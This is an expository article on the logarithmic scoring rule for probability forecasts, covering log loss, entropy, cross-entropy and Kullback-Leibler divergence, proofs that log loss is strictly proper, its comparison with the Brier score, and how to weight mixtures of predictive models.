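# The logarithmic scoring rule for weighting mixtures of predictive models, and its link to entropy

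## Probability forecasts, log loss, entropy and mixtures

The logarithmic scoring rule is a method for grading probability forecasts. The score is the logarithm of the probability forecast for the outcome that occurred. Analysts can use it to grade forecasts of weather, floods, epidemics and financial risk, and Metaculus, a website that gathers forecasts from the public, uses a logarithmic score. When several statistical models predict the same thing, an analyst can also use the rule to decide how much weight each model gets in an average of their probabilities. In both uses the rule is closely tied to entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty in information theory.

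I. J. Good proposed the logarithmic scoring rule in *Rational Decisions* (1952), a paper based on a lecture he gave to the Royal Statistical Society in September 1951. He wanted to encourage people to make accurate probability estimates, and he mentioned a connection with information theory. Shannon had defined entropy four years earlier, in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948), to measure how much information a source of messages produces. The averaging of forecasts had a separate origin. In 1961 Mervyn Stone used the name "opinion pool" for a weighted average of the probabilities given by people who want the same things but disagree on what is likely. He left the choice of weights open, remarking only that equal weights would make the pool democratic.

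### A forecast and its loss

A probability forecast assigns a probability to each outcome in a fixed list, where exactly one outcome will occur. The probabilities sum to one, so a single number is enough for a yes/no question. For example, a 0.7 chance of rain implies a 0.3 chance of no rain.

Log loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to the outcome that occurred. Lower is better.

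| Probability on the outcome that occurred | Log loss (nats) |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.105 |
| 0.5 | 0.693 |
| 0.1 | 2.303 |
| 0.01 | 4.605 |

A forecaster who gives probability 1 to the outcome that occurs has a loss of zero. Each halving of that probability adds 0.693 to the loss, whether from 0.9 to 0.45 or from 0.02 to 0.01, so the loss grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. A forecaster who gives probability zero to an outcome that then occurs has an infinite loss, and their total loss stays infinite however good their later forecasts are.

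Log loss is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural and in bits, a word Shannon credited to J. W. Tukey, when the base is 2. One bit equals 0.693 nats. Changing the base multiplies every loss by the same constant, so it does not change the ranking of forecasters. The sign is also a convention. In *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, Waghmare and Ziegel (2025) note that higher scores are better in the influential 2007 treatment by Gneiting and Raftery, while lower scores are better in most recent work. The "log score" of the first convention is log loss with its sign reversed.

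Log loss depends only on the probability a forecaster gave to the outcome that happened, not on how the rest was spread over the other outcomes. Suppose one forecast gives 0.5 to dry weather, 0.3 to rain and 0.2 to snow, and another gives 0.5, 0.49 and 0.01. If the day is dry, both lose 0.693. Statisticians call a rule with this feature local. Log loss is also strictly proper, meaning that forecasters minimize their expected loss only by reporting the probabilities they believe. According to Strimmer Lab's statistics lecture notes, *Evaluation*, it is the only local rule that is strictly proper. This holds only with three or more outcomes, because in a yes/no question one probability determines the other, so every rule is local.

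### Why losses add up

Suppose a forecaster answers three yes/no questions and gives the actual answers probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. The log losses are 0.105, 0.693 and 2.303 nats, which sum to 3.101. The product of the probabilities, 0.045, is the probability the forecaster gave to the whole series of answers, and its negative logarithm is also 3.101. Because the logarithm turns products into sums, the total loss over a series equals the loss on the series taken as a single event. If one forecaster's total loss is 2.303 nats lower than another's, the first gave the whole series ten times as much probability.

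This holds even when the events depend on one another, provided each forecast takes account of the outcomes before it. *A tutorial introduction to the minimum description length principle*, which covers choosing models by how briefly they encode the data, derives the identity from the definition of conditional probability. Any probability distribution over a whole sequence can therefore also be used to predict the sequence one step at a time.

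Summing the log losses of forecasts made in advance treats the events as independent, whatever the forecaster believes about them. Suppose a coin has either two heads or two tails, with equal probability, and lands heads twice. A forecaster who learns from the first toss gives probability 0.5 to the first head and 1 to the second, for a total loss of 0.693. This equals the loss on the probability of 0.5 that the forecaster gave to two heads before the first toss. If the forecaster instead makes both single-toss forecasts in advance, each is 0.5 and the losses sum to 1.386.

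In *Scoring Rules for Forecast Verification*, Benedetti (2010) set out to find a measure of forecast quality that is additive, local and strictly proper. The logarithmic score is the measure that meets all three requirements. It also has a practical benefit because, as Waghmare and Ziegel point out, fitting a model by minimising its log loss on past data is the same as maximum likelihood, the most widely used method of estimation in statistics.

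### Entropy, cross-entropy and divergence

Before an event, one can ask what loss to expect. Suppose that the true chance of rain is 0.7 and a forecaster says so. With probability 0.7 the loss will be 0.357, and with probability 0.3 it will be 1.204, which averages to 0.611. This is the entropy of the event: the expected log loss of a forecaster whose probabilities are exactly right. For a yes/no question with probability q of yes,

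H(q) = −q ln q − (1 − q) ln(1 − q).

Entropy is zero when the outcome is certain and reaches its maximum, 0.693, when q is one half. No forecaster can achieve an expected loss below the entropy.

A forecaster with the wrong probabilities should expect to lose more. If the true chance is q and the forecast is r, the expected log loss is the cross-entropy,

H(q, r) = −q ln r − (1 − q) ln(1 − r).

The excess of cross-entropy over entropy is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, written KL(q, r), so that

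cross-entropy = entropy + divergence.

The split separates two causes of loss. Entropy comes from the event and falls on every forecaster alike, while divergence comes from the forecaster's error. With a true chance of rain of 0.7 the entropy is 0.611 throughout, and only the other figures change:

| Forecast of rain | Cross-entropy | Divergence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.082 |
| 0.7 | 0.611 | 0 |
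| 0.9 | 0.765 | 0.154 |
| 0.99 | 1.389 | 0.778 |

When the true probability is 0.7, forecasts of 0.5 and 0.9 are both off by 0.2, but the overconfident forecast of 0.9 adds nearly twice as much expected loss. Divergence also depends on the order of its arguments, so it is not a distance in the ordinary sense. Forecasting 0.9 when the truth is 0.7 adds 0.154 nats, while forecasting 0.7 when the truth is 0.9 adds 0.116.

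With more outcomes the formulas simply gain terms. If outcome i has true probability qᵢ and forecast probability rᵢ, then

H(q) = −Σ qᵢ ln qᵢ, H(q, r) = −Σ qᵢ ln rᵢ, KL(q, r) = Σ qᵢ ln(qᵢ / rᵢ),

where an outcome of true probability zero contributes nothing. Let dry weather have probability 1/2, rain 1/3 and snow 1/6. The entropy is 1.011 nats. A forecaster who gives each outcome 1/3 will lose 1.099 whatever happens, so the divergence is 0.087.

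Shannon used these same three probabilities to explain a condition that any measure of uncertainty should meet. The total uncertainty should be the same whether the weather is settled in one step or in two, first whether anything will fall from the sky (1/2 each way) and then, if so, whether it will be rain (2/3) or snow (1/3). The first step has an entropy of 0.693. The second has an entropy of 0.637 but is needed only half the time, so the total is 0.693 + 0.637/2 = 1.011, the same as for a single step. Shannon proved that, apart from the choice of unit, entropy is the only measure that meets this condition, varies continuously with the probabilities and grows with the number of equally likely outcomes.

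### Quantities on a continuous scale

A share's return or tomorrow's temperature can take any value in a range, and the probability of any exact value is zero. The forecast is then a probability density, a curve for which the area under it over an interval is the probability of landing in that interval. Log loss becomes minus the logarithm of the curve's height at the observed value. Sums become integrals, and the identity linking cross-entropy, entropy and divergence still holds.

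A density, unlike a probability, can exceed one, so the loss can be negative. The loss also depends on the units. If the forecast for tomorrow's return is a normal distribution with mean zero and a standard deviation of one percentage point, and the return is exactly zero, the density in percentage points is 0.399 and the loss is 0.919. If the same return is measured as a fraction, with one per cent written as 0.01, the density is 39.9 and the loss is −3.686. The change of units lowers both the loss and the entropy of the forecast by 4.605, the natural logarithm of 100.

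Changing units does not affect the difference in log loss between two forecasts. A rival whose curve is twice as wide has a log loss 0.693 higher on that day in either unit. In general, a change of scale shifts both terms in a divergence equally, so the shifts cancel. Strimmer Lab adds that, among the divergences belonging to proper scoring rules, only Kullback-Leibler is unaffected by every change of coordinates. A log loss of −3 for a continuous quantity is therefore meaningful only in comparison with the log loss of another forecast of the same quantity in the same units.

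### Mixtures and their weights

A mixture, or linear pool, is a weighted average of several models' probabilities for each outcome, with non-negative weights that sum to one. If one model gives rain a probability of 0.9 and another gives it 0.3, with weights of 0.75 and 0.25, the mixture gives rain a probability of 0.75. For continuous quantities, the weights average the models' probability densities, so a mixture of two bell curves with well-separated centres has two humps. Sampling from a mixture is equivalent to choosing a model at random according to the weights, then drawing the outcome from that model.

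Before choosing weights, it helps to distinguish how good a forecast was, how good its author expects it to be, and how much weight it should get in an average. People often confuse these.

Log loss scores a forecast against the actual outcome. A single outcome is weak evidence of how good a forecaster is, because an overconfident forecast often turns out well. In the rain example, where the true chance is 0.7, a forecaster who says 0.99 has a log loss of only 0.010 if it rains, while one who says 0.6 has a loss of 0.511. Over many such days, the first forecaster does worse, with an average loss of 1.389 against 0.632.

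A forecaster's expected log loss, calculated under their own forecast, is the entropy of that forecast, so it can be computed from the forecast alone before the outcome is known. A forecaster who says 0.99 expects to lose 0.056 nats, and one who says 0.6 expects to lose 0.673. A low expected loss reflects confidence, and is a good sign only if that confidence is warranted. The forecaster who says 0.99 is overconfident, and their true average loss is about 25 times what they expect.

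A model's best weight in a mixture depends on the other models in it. Take two yes/no questions that have already resolved. Model A gave the actual answers probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, for a total log loss of 1.833. Model B gave them 0.25 and 0.6, for a slightly worse loss of 1.897. An equal mixture gives them 0.525 and 0.4, and its loss of 1.561 beats both models because each did well on the question where the other did poorly. Now suppose Model C gave 0.79 and 0.2. Its loss of 1.845 is better than Model B's, but mixing it with Model A can never improve on Model A alone, so its best weight in that pair is zero. Two questions are far too few to set weights for future use, but even with two thousand, ranking models by their individual losses does not give the weights for their average.

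## A question with three answers: why log loss rewards honest forecasts

A forecaster must predict how a struggling bank will end the year. They believe there is a 0.5 chance that another bank will have taken it over, a 0.3 chance that it will still be independent, and a 0.2 chance that regulators will have closed it. They can report these probabilities or any others.

If they report what they believe, they lose 0.693 nats after a takeover, 1.204 if the bank stays independent and 1.609 if it closes. Weighted by their own probabilities, these losses average 1.030, which is the entropy of their belief. If they instead report 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 to look more decisive, the possible losses become 0.357, 1.609 and 2.303, and the average rises to 1.122. The exaggeration raises their expected loss by 0.092 nats, which is the Kullback-Leibler divergence with the belief as q and the report as r.

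A simpler rule, the linear rule, scores a forecast by the probability it gave to the true answer. The honest report then scores 0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 0.38 on average, and the exaggerated report scores 0.43. Claiming to be certain of a takeover scores 0.5, the highest possible average, so the linear rule rewards forecasters for hiding all their doubts.

The same thing happens with probability densities. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, the report version of their 2007 paper, consider a forecaster whose belief is a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation one. If the score is the height of the reported density at the outcome, the forecaster expects 0.282 from reporting this belief honestly, but 0.383 from reporting a uniform distribution between −0.5 and 0.5. Meteorologists proposed a score of this kind in 1999, based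 on the probability assigned near the observed value, and Gneiting and Raftery point out that it is not proper. Influenza forecasters in the United States later used a modified log score that is also not proper.

### Two proofs

The first proof that log loss is strictly proper uses the fact that ln x is at most x − 1 for every positive x, with equality only at x = 1. This is because the difference x − 1 − ln x has slope 1 − 1/x, which is negative below x = 1 and positive above it, so the difference falls to zero at x = 1 and rises afterwards.

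Let q be the belief and r the report. For each answer, put the ratio rᵢ/qᵢ in place of x:

ln(rᵢ/qᵢ) ≤ rᵢ/qᵢ − 1.

Multiply both sides by qᵢ and add up the answers:

Σ qᵢ ln(rᵢ/qᵢ) ≤ Σ rᵢ − Σ qᵢ = 1 − 1 = 0.

The left side is −KL(q, r), so the divergence is never negative and the cross-entropy is never less than the entropy. This is Gibbs' inequality. The two are equal only when rᵢ = qᵢ for every answer, so every dishonest report has a strictly higher expected loss.

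For the exaggerated report on the bank, the ratios are 1.4, 0.667 and 0.5. Their logarithms, weighted by the beliefs, sum to −0.092. The values of x − 1 are 0.4, −0.333 and −0.5, and their weighted sum is exactly zero. If the forecaster thinks an answer is impossible, that answer drops out of the sum on the left. The reported probabilities of the remaining answers then add up to one or less, so the inequality still holds.

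The proof also holds when q represents the true chances rather than a belief, so no forecaster can have an expected log loss below the entropy of those chances.

The second proof uses calculus. The forecaster wants to minimise −Σ qᵢ ln rᵢ while keeping the sum of the rᵢ at one. A Lagrange multiplier λ, the standard device for such constraints, turns this into minimising

−Σ qᵢ ln rᵢ + λ(Σ rᵢ − 1).

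Setting the derivative with respect to each rᵢ to zero gives qᵢ/rᵢ = λ, or rᵢ = qᵢ/λ. Since the beliefs and the reports both sum to one, λ must be one, so each report equals the corresponding belief. This point is a minimum because −ln r curves upwards everywhere.

The ratio qᵢ/rᵢ is the rate at which the expected loss falls as the forecaster adds probability to answer i. At the exaggerated report the rates are 0.71 for a takeover, 1.5 for independence and 2 for closure. Moving 0.01 of probability from takeover to closure lowers the expected loss by about 0.012. The three rates are equal only at the honest report, where moving probability between answers can't lower the expected loss. Under the linear rule the rates are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 whatever the forecaster reports, so moving more probability to the takeover always lowers the expected loss.

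### Every proper rule has an entropy

Log loss is one of infinitely many strictly proper rules. Its main rival is the Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950. For each answer, take the difference between the forecast probability and the result, counted as 1 for the answer that occurred and 0 for the others, then square the differences and add them up. Lower is better. If answer i occurs, the score equals

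1 − 2rᵢ + Σ rⱼ².

The middle term is twice the linear score. The last term is a penalty that grows as the forecast concentrates on fewer answers, and this penalty gives an honest forecast the best expected score.

| Report (takeover, independent, closed) | Expected linear payment (higher is better) | Expected Brier score | Expected log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 0.38 | 0.62 | 1.030 |
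| 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.43 | 0.68 | 1.122 |
| 0.6, 0.4, 0 | 0.42 | 0.68 | infinite |
| 1, 0, 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 | infinite |

John McCarthy found in 1956 what all proper rules for a finite list of answers have in common. Leonard Savage developed the result in 1971, and Hendrickson and Buehler (1971) used convex analysis to generalise it in *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasters*. Gneiting and Raftery later gave a simpler and more general version.

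The possible beliefs about the bank form a triangle, with certainty in one answer at each corner. Plotting an honest forecaster's expected loss as a height above each belief gives a surface, which is the rule's entropy function. A rule is proper exactly when this surface is concave, like a dome without dents, and the losses for each report come from a flat sheet that touches the surface at that report. The loss is the sheet's height at the corner for the answer that occurred.

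Because the sheet is flat, its height above any belief is the average of its corner heights, weighted by that belief, which is the expected loss. The sheet is never below the dome, so the expected loss is lowest when the sheet touches the dome at the forecaster's own belief. For log loss, the sheet that touches at 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 has corner heights of 0.357, 1.609 and 2.303. Its height above the forecaster's real belief is 1.122 and the dome's height there is 1.030, so the gap is again 0.092.

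Conversely, under any proper rule, an honest forecaster's expected loss is concave. For any fixed report, the expected loss is a flat sheet over the triangle. The honest forecaster's expected loss at each point is the height of the lowest sheet there, and the minimum of a collection of flat sheets is always concave.

As a formula, if H is the entropy function and hᵢ its slope with respect to the probability of answer i, the loss when answer i occurs is

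H(r) + hᵢ − Σ rⱼhⱼ.

Shannon entropy has slopes −ln rᵢ − 1, so the formula reduces to −ln rᵢ, which is log loss. The Brier score comes from the quadratic 1 − Σ rⱼ², with slopes −2rᵢ. The Brier divergence is the sum of squared differences between belief and report, which for the exaggerated forecast is 0.04 + 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.06.

If the dome has flat parts, a rule can be proper without being strictly proper. Take a rule whose loss is 1 if the answer the forecaster rated most likely does not occur, and 0 if it does. The honest report, the exaggerated one and total certainty in a takeover all have an expected loss of 0.5, so the forecaster has no reason either to lie or to report their doubts.

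### Looking only at the answer that occurred

Log loss is local, meaning it depends only on the probability given to the true answer, whereas the Brier score also depends on how the forecaster divided the rest. Suppose a rival reports 0.55 for a takeover, 0.45 for independence and zero for closure, and a takeover follows. The rival gave the takeover more probability than the honest forecaster did, so the rival has the better log loss, 0.598 against 0.693, but the worse Brier score, 0.405 against 0.38.

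*Some Comparisons among Quadratic, Spherical, and Logarithmic Scoring Rules* (Bickel, 2007) counts this possibility against the Brier score, since students graded this way would probably find it unfair. It seldom matters over a long test. Bickel compared the rules on exams that 1,030 Stanford students took over five years, and the rankings by total score were almost identical (rank correlation 0.991).

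Emir Shuford, Arthur Albert and Edward Massengill proved in 1966 that, with three or more answers, log loss is essentially the only smooth local rule that is proper. Bernardo's *Expected Information as Expected Utility* (1979) gave the corresponding result for densities. To see why the first result holds, suppose the loss is a function f of the probability on the true answer. By the calculus in the second proof, honesty can be best only if qᵢ f′(qᵢ) is the same for every answer. For the bank, this means that 0.5 f′(0.5) = 0.3 f′(0.3) = 0.2 f′(0.2). Any two positive numbers that sum to less than one can appear together in a belief, because a third answer can take up the remaining probability. So x f′(x) must be the same for all x between 0 and 1. Only multiples of ln x, plus a constant, have this property.

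With two answers the argument fails because the probabilities must be x and 1 − x, so the condition links f′(x) only to f′(1 − x), and many functions satisfy it. One is (1 − x)², the Brier score for a single yes/no question when only the probability of the actual answer counts. *In Favor of Logarithmic Scoring*, by McCutcheon, gives another, which adds to this score a penalty of 3 when the true answer got a probability below 1/3, a penalty of 1 when it got between 1/3 and 2/3, and nothing above that. This rule jumps at 1/3 and 2/3 but is still strictly proper. McCutcheon proves that no such rule exists with three answers, so the argument there doesn't need to assume that the rule is smooth.

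Relaxing locality makes other rules possible. Dawid, Lauritzen and Parry (2012), in *Proper Local Scoring Rules on Discrete Sample Spaces*, let the score also depend on the probabilities of neighbouring outcomes. For densities, Waghmare and Ziegel describe a rule that uses the slope and curvature of the logarithm of the forecast curve at the observed value. This rule can be used even when the area under the curve is too hard to compute.

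Whether locality is desirable depends on the question. Bernardo argued that in judging a scientist's conclusions, only the probability placed very near the true value should count. Gneiting and Raftery consider this debatable, and note that atmospheric scientists have preferred rules that give credit for near misses. If the temperature turns out to be 20 degrees, a forecast that put most of its probability on 19 seems better than one that put most on 5, but log loss scores the two equally if both gave 20 the same probability. The bank's three possible outcomes have no natural order, so the objection has less force there.

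### The case for log loss

McCutcheon holds that log loss should be the clear favourite and perhaps the only serious contender. One of the arguments is that a score should not depend on forecasts about something nobody observed. Suppose someone tosses a possibly biased coin, and rolls a possibly biased die only if the coin lands tails. Amy gives heads 0.7, tails followed by a six 0.1, and tails followed by another number 0.2. Beatrice gives 0.7, 0.15 and 0.15. If the coin lands heads, their log losses are equal because both gave heads 0.7, but Amy's Brier score is 0.14 and Beatrice's is 0.135. Amy does worse only because of her forecast for a die that was never rolled.

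Another argument for log loss is that when a forecaster treats events as independent, the losses on each event add up to the loss on the joint outcome. Suppose one forecaster gives rain a probability of 1/2 in New York and 1/2 in Tokyo, while another gives 1/3 and 4/5. Both treat the cities as independent, and it rains in both. If the Brier score treats the cities as two yes/no questions and adds the squared error for rain in each, the second forecaster has the lower loss, 0.484 against 0.5. If it treats them as one question with four answers, the first has the lower loss, 0.75 against 0.844. The log losses are 1.386 for the first forecaster and 1.322 for the second either way. With the Brier score, the way the questions are divided can therefore change which forecaster wins.

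For yes/no forecasts, all scoring rules are local, so the case for log loss needs a reason other than locality. Vovk (2015), in *The fundamental nature of the log loss function*, compares forecasting methods over infinite sequences of outcomes. He calls a method optimal for a sequence if its total loss never exceeds that of an ideal strategy with unlimited computing time by more than a fixed amount. Any method that is optimal under log loss is also optimal under the Brier score and a broad class of other proper rules, but a method that is optimal under one of those rules may not be optimal under log loss.

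Log loss can reveal that a method lowers its forecasts too slowly for an event that never happens, even when the Brier score does not. For example, a method might give the event a probability of t to the power −0.75 at each step t, starting from the second, so that its forecasts shrink towards zero. Its total Brier score, counting one squared error per step, always stays below 1.62, but its total log loss is about 37 nats after 10,000 steps and grows without limit.

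The advantage comes entirely from forecasts near 0 and 1. Vovk shows that if forecasts must stay at least a fixed distance from 0 and 1, as is common in machine learning, the same methods are optimal under every rule in the class. The result also concerns infinite sequences and ignores fixed differences in total loss, so it gives little guidance on which rule to use for fifty questions.

### The case against: very small probabilities

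The report of 0.6, 0.4 and 0 has an expected Brier score of 0.68, the same as the exaggerated report. Its expected log loss is infinite, because the forecaster believes closure has a 0.2 chance but gave it a probability of zero. Selten (1998), in *Axiomatic Characterization of the Quadratic Scoring Rule*, objected that under log loss, giving zero to something extremely improbable becomes "an unforgivable sin". Even Shuford, Albert and Massengill, who proved the result in favour of log loss, asked how anyone could give a student a score of minus infinity.

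McCutcheon answers that an infinite penalty is appropriate, because someone who really gave an outcome zero probability would bet any sum against it at any odds, and go on betting while they lost. A forecaster can also easily avoid the penalty, since assigning a probability of one in a trillion limits the loss to 27.6 nats. This is a good answer for a person choosing numbers, but it helps less with computer models. Vovk acknowledges that log loss often gives state-of-the-art algorithms an infinite average on large test sets, which is one reason the Brier score is popular.

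Selten's other objection applies even if nobody reports a probability of zero. He argued that there is usually no good theoretical reason to give something a probability of 10⁻⁵ rather than 10⁻¹⁰, yet the difference can decide a comparison between two theories. McCutcheon replies with the example of a coin that has a 10⁻⁵ chance of landing on its edge or flying off into space. A forecaster who reports 10⁻¹⁰ adds only 0.0001 nats to their expected loss, and one who reports 10⁻⁵⁰ adds 0.001. A forecaster can also face many outcomes that all have tiny probabilities, such as the 2⁶³ possible sets of results in a 64-player knockout tournament, and can then calculate each probability from sensible forecasts of single matches.

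The reply holds in expectation, but Selten's worry is about single comparisons. If the coin lands on its edge, the forecaster who gave this outcome probability 10⁻¹⁰ loses 11.5 nats more than one who gave it 10⁻⁵, enough to cancel a lead of 0.01 nats per question built up over 1,150 questions.

A result that Mark Schervish published in 1989, and that Gneiting and Raftery restate, explains this sensitivity. Suppose people use a yes/no forecast to decide whether to pay for a precaution, and each acts if the probability exceeds their own threshold. Under mild conditions, any proper rule adds up the costs of their wrong decisions over all thresholds, and rules differ in the weight they give to each threshold. The Brier score weights all thresholds equally. Log loss weights a threshold x by 1/(x(1 − x)), so a threshold of 1 per cent counts about 25 times as much as one of 50 per cent. Log loss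 suits users for whom the difference between one in a hundred and one in a thousand matters, while the Brier score is better for users who would act the same way in both cases.

Selten also wanted symmetry. He thought that if one of two theories is right and nobody knows which, the expected penalty for using the wrong one should be the same in either case. The Brier score meets this condition. Its penalty is 0.06 when the bank's true chances are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and the forecast is 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and it is still 0.06 when the two are swapped. For log loss, the penalty is 0.092 in the first case and 0.085 in the second.

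McCutcheon rejects the symmetry condition using two forecasters who each make one mistake. The first gives event A a probability of 1/2 when the truth is 1/4, and the second gives an independent event B a probability of 1/4 when the truth is 1/2. The expected Brier penalties for these mistakes are equal. But if each also forecasts the other's event perfectly, and both are scored on the four combinations of A and B, the second forecaster's expected Brier score is worse, at 0.766 against 0.75. Under log loss, perfect forecasts of an independent event leave the penalties unchanged. Someone who cares more about symmetry than about penalties adding up across independent events may still accept the condition.

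When forecasts are probability densities, log loss has no lower limit either. Gneiting and Raftery report that forecasters in a 2005 challenge could improve their log scores by placing tall, narrow spikes of density on the values the target could take. The problem goes away if forecasts assign probabilities to those values directly.

### What propriety does not promise

Two proper scoring rules can rank the same imperfect forecasts differently. Propriety also concerns only expected scores, so a forecaster with a goal other than the best expected score may do better by misreporting.

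One such case is a forecaster who dislikes risk. Bickel notes that the theory assumes each extra point is worth the same to the forecaster. Suppose large losses hurt disproportionately, so that the forecaster minimises the average of 1/r, the exponential of log loss. The best report on the bank is then proportional to the square roots of the beliefs: 0.42, 0.32 and 0.26, which are closer to equal than the beliefs themselves. Bickel found such distortions small in many situations, and smallest for log loss when utility is exponential. But they can be large. Allan Murphy and Robert Winkler had earlier calculated, using the Brier score and a different form of risk aversion, that a forecaster who believed 0.9 would do best to report about 0.64.

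Processing the scores afterwards can also weaken the incentive to forecast honestly. Meteorologists often report a skill score, which rescales the average score so that a reference forecast gets 0 and a perfect one gets 1. Gneiting and Raftery note that skill scores are generally not proper, even when the underlying rule is. Murphy showed that for skill scores based on the Brier score, the gain from misreporting becomes negligible as the number of forecasts grows.

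A prize for first place does more damage. Suppose a rival holds the same beliefs about the bank and reports them honestly, and the lower log loss wins the whole prize. An honest report always ties and wins half the prize. A report of 0.51, 0.31 and 0.18 wins outright unless regulators close the bank, so it has a 0.8 chance of the full prize, yet it raises expected log loss by only 0.001 nats. In a large field, the winner is likely to be someone whose bold forecasts happened to be right, so contestants have reason to exaggerate much more than this.

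Both proofs also hold q fixed while r varies, which assumes that the report does not affect the outcome. Suppose that publishing a 0.9 chance of closure would scare depositors into withdrawing their money, raising the true chance of closure to 0.9, with 0.06 for a takeover and 0.04 for independence. The forecast would then be exactly right, with an expected log loss of 0.392. Publishing 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, which would leave depositors calm, has an expected loss of 1.030. Both forecasts are honest given their effects, but the one that makes the bank more likely to close has the better expected score.

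## Two models that disagree: the expected log loss of a mixture and the entropy of the average

Model A gives a probability of 0.9 that a river will flood this spring, and model B gives 0.2. Weighting them equally gives a forecast of 0.55, which has an entropy of 0.688 nats. This is also the expected log loss if A or B generates the outcome, each with probability 0.5. Otherwise the expected loss can be higher or lower, and minimizing the entropy is a poor way to choose weights.

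### When one of the models generates the outcome

Suppose a computer simulates the river. It tosses a fair coin to choose a model, then produces a flood with the probability that the chosen model gives. The analyst knows this procedure but not how the coin landed, and must give a single forecast r.

If the computer chose A, the expected loss is the cross-entropy H(0.9, r). If it chose B, the expected loss is H(0.2, r). Averaging the two gives

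½ H(0.9, r) + ½ H(0.2, r) = −0.55 ln r − 0.45 ln(1 − r).

The right-hand side is the cross-entropy of 0.55 and r. By Gibbs' inequality, it is smallest when r is 0.55, where it equals the entropy of 0.55, which is 0.688.

The proof is the same for any number of models and outcomes. Let model k have weight wₖ and probabilities pₖ, and let m = Σ wₖ pₖ be the average prediction. Cross-entropy is linear in the probabilities of the outcomes, so

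Σ wₖ H(pₖ, r) = H(m, r) = H(m) + KL(m, r).

Only the last term depends on the forecast, and it is zero when r = m. The average is therefore the best single forecast, and its expected log loss is the entropy of the average.

In the simulation, any other forecast does worse than the arithmetic average of the two models. Using A's 0.9 every time loses 1.094 nats on average, and using B's 0.2 loses 0.986. The geometric average, 0.6, loses slightly more than the arithmetic one, at 0.693.

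### Average entropy plus disagreement

The cross-entropy of a model and the average is the model's own entropy plus its divergence from the average. Putting r = m in the formula above therefore gives

H(m) = Σ wₖ H(pₖ) + Σ wₖ KL(pₖ, m).

The entropy of the average is the average of the models' entropies plus a term that measures their disagreement.

| Model that generates the outcome | Its entropy | Its divergence from 0.55 | Expected loss of forecasting 0.55 |
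|---|---|---|---|
| A (0.9) | 0.325 | 0.293 | 0.618 |
| B (0.2) | 0.500 | 0.258 | 0.758 |
| Average | 0.413 | 0.275 | 0.688 |

An analyst who knew which model the computer had chosen would still lose 0.413 nats on average, because neither model predicts the outcome with certainty. The other 0.275 nats come from not knowing which model it chose. *Game theory, maximum entropy, minimum discrepancy and robust Bayesian decision theory* (Grünwald and Dawid, 2004) calls this second amount the expected value of information, since it is the most extra loss that an analyst who cares only about log loss should accept in order to learn which model is at work.

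The disagreement term is usually called the Jensen-Shannon divergence. Nielsen (2021), in *Jensen-Shannon divergence and diversity index*, traces the name to a 1991 paper by Jianhua Lin. Robin Sibson had reached the same quantity in 1969 by asking which single distribution has the smallest average divergence from a weighted set of distributions. The answer is again their weighted average, because the average divergence equals the average cross-entropy minus the average entropy of the models, which does not depend on the forecast.

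Disagreement also measures how much we learn from the outcome, on average, about which model is correct. Before the spring, A and B are equally likely to be correct, so the entropy is 0.693 nats. A flood raises the probability of A to 0.45/0.55 = 0.818, which lowers the entropy to 0.474. A spring without a flood reduces the probability of A to 0.111, which lowers the entropy to 0.349. The expected entropy after the spring is 0.55 × 0.474 + 0.45 × 0.349 = 0.418, so the outcome reduces the entropy by 0.275 nats on average, which is the mutual information between model and outcome.

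The two figures match because the total uncertainty about the model and the outcome is the same whichever we learn first, a condition Shannon required of any measure of uncertainty. Learning the model first gives a total of 0.693 + 0.413 = 1.106 nats, and learning the outcome first gives 0.688 + 0.418 = 1.106 nats. An outcome cannot remove more uncertainty about the model than there was before, so the disagreement is at most 0.693 nats between two equally weighted models and at most 2.303 nats between ten.

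Every proper scoring rule has a split of this kind. With the Brier score, the entropy of the equal mixture is 0.495, the sum of an average entropy of 0.25 and a disagreement of 0.245. *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (Krüger, 2025) applies the split to a New York Federal Reserve survey in which 21,469 consumers gave probabilities for different ranges of inflation. Under a relative of the Brier score for ordered categories, disagreement made up 41 per cent of the entropy of the pooled forecast, close to its share in the river example.

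The share can also change quickly. Krüger pooled two forecasts of current-quarter US inflation, one based on a survey of professional economists and one from a statistical model. Disagreement averaged 6.5 per cent of the pool's entropy, but reached 46.6 per cent in the last quarter of 2008 and 52.4 per cent in the second quarter of 2020. In both quarters the professionals, who had fresher information, forecast lower inflation and were closer to what happened. The size of the disagreement term does not indicate which forecast is better.

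### When the outcomes follow some other probability

Real rivers do not draw a model before they flood. Suppose the real chance of a flood is q, which may match neither model nor their average. The expected log loss of the mixture is then the cross-entropy

H(q, m) = H(q) + KL(q, m).

The entropy on the right is that of the floods, and the mixture's own entropy no longer appears.

For a yes/no question, the mixture's own entropy misses the expected loss by

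H(q, m) − H(m) = (m − q) ln(m/(1 − m)).

The mixture's expected log loss equals the entropy of the average only if the average is exactly right or is 0.5, in which case the loss is 0.693 whatever happens. With m = 0.55, the entropy is 0.688, but the expected loss is 0.608 if the real chance is 0.95 and 0.778 if it is 0.1.

The weights should therefore bring the average as close as possible to q. A weight of w on A gives a forecast of 0.2 + 0.7w, so the best weight is (q − 0.2)/0.7 when q lies between the two models' forecasts. Outside that range, the model with the forecast nearer to q should get all the weight.

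| Real chance of a flood | Loss of the equal mixture | Best weight on A | Loss at the best weight | Excess over the entropy of the floods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.778 | 0 | 0.362 | 0.037 |
| 0.55 | 0.688 | 1/2 | 0.688 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.678 | 4/7 | 0.673 | 0 |
| 0.95 | 0.608 | 1 | 0.215 | 0.017 |

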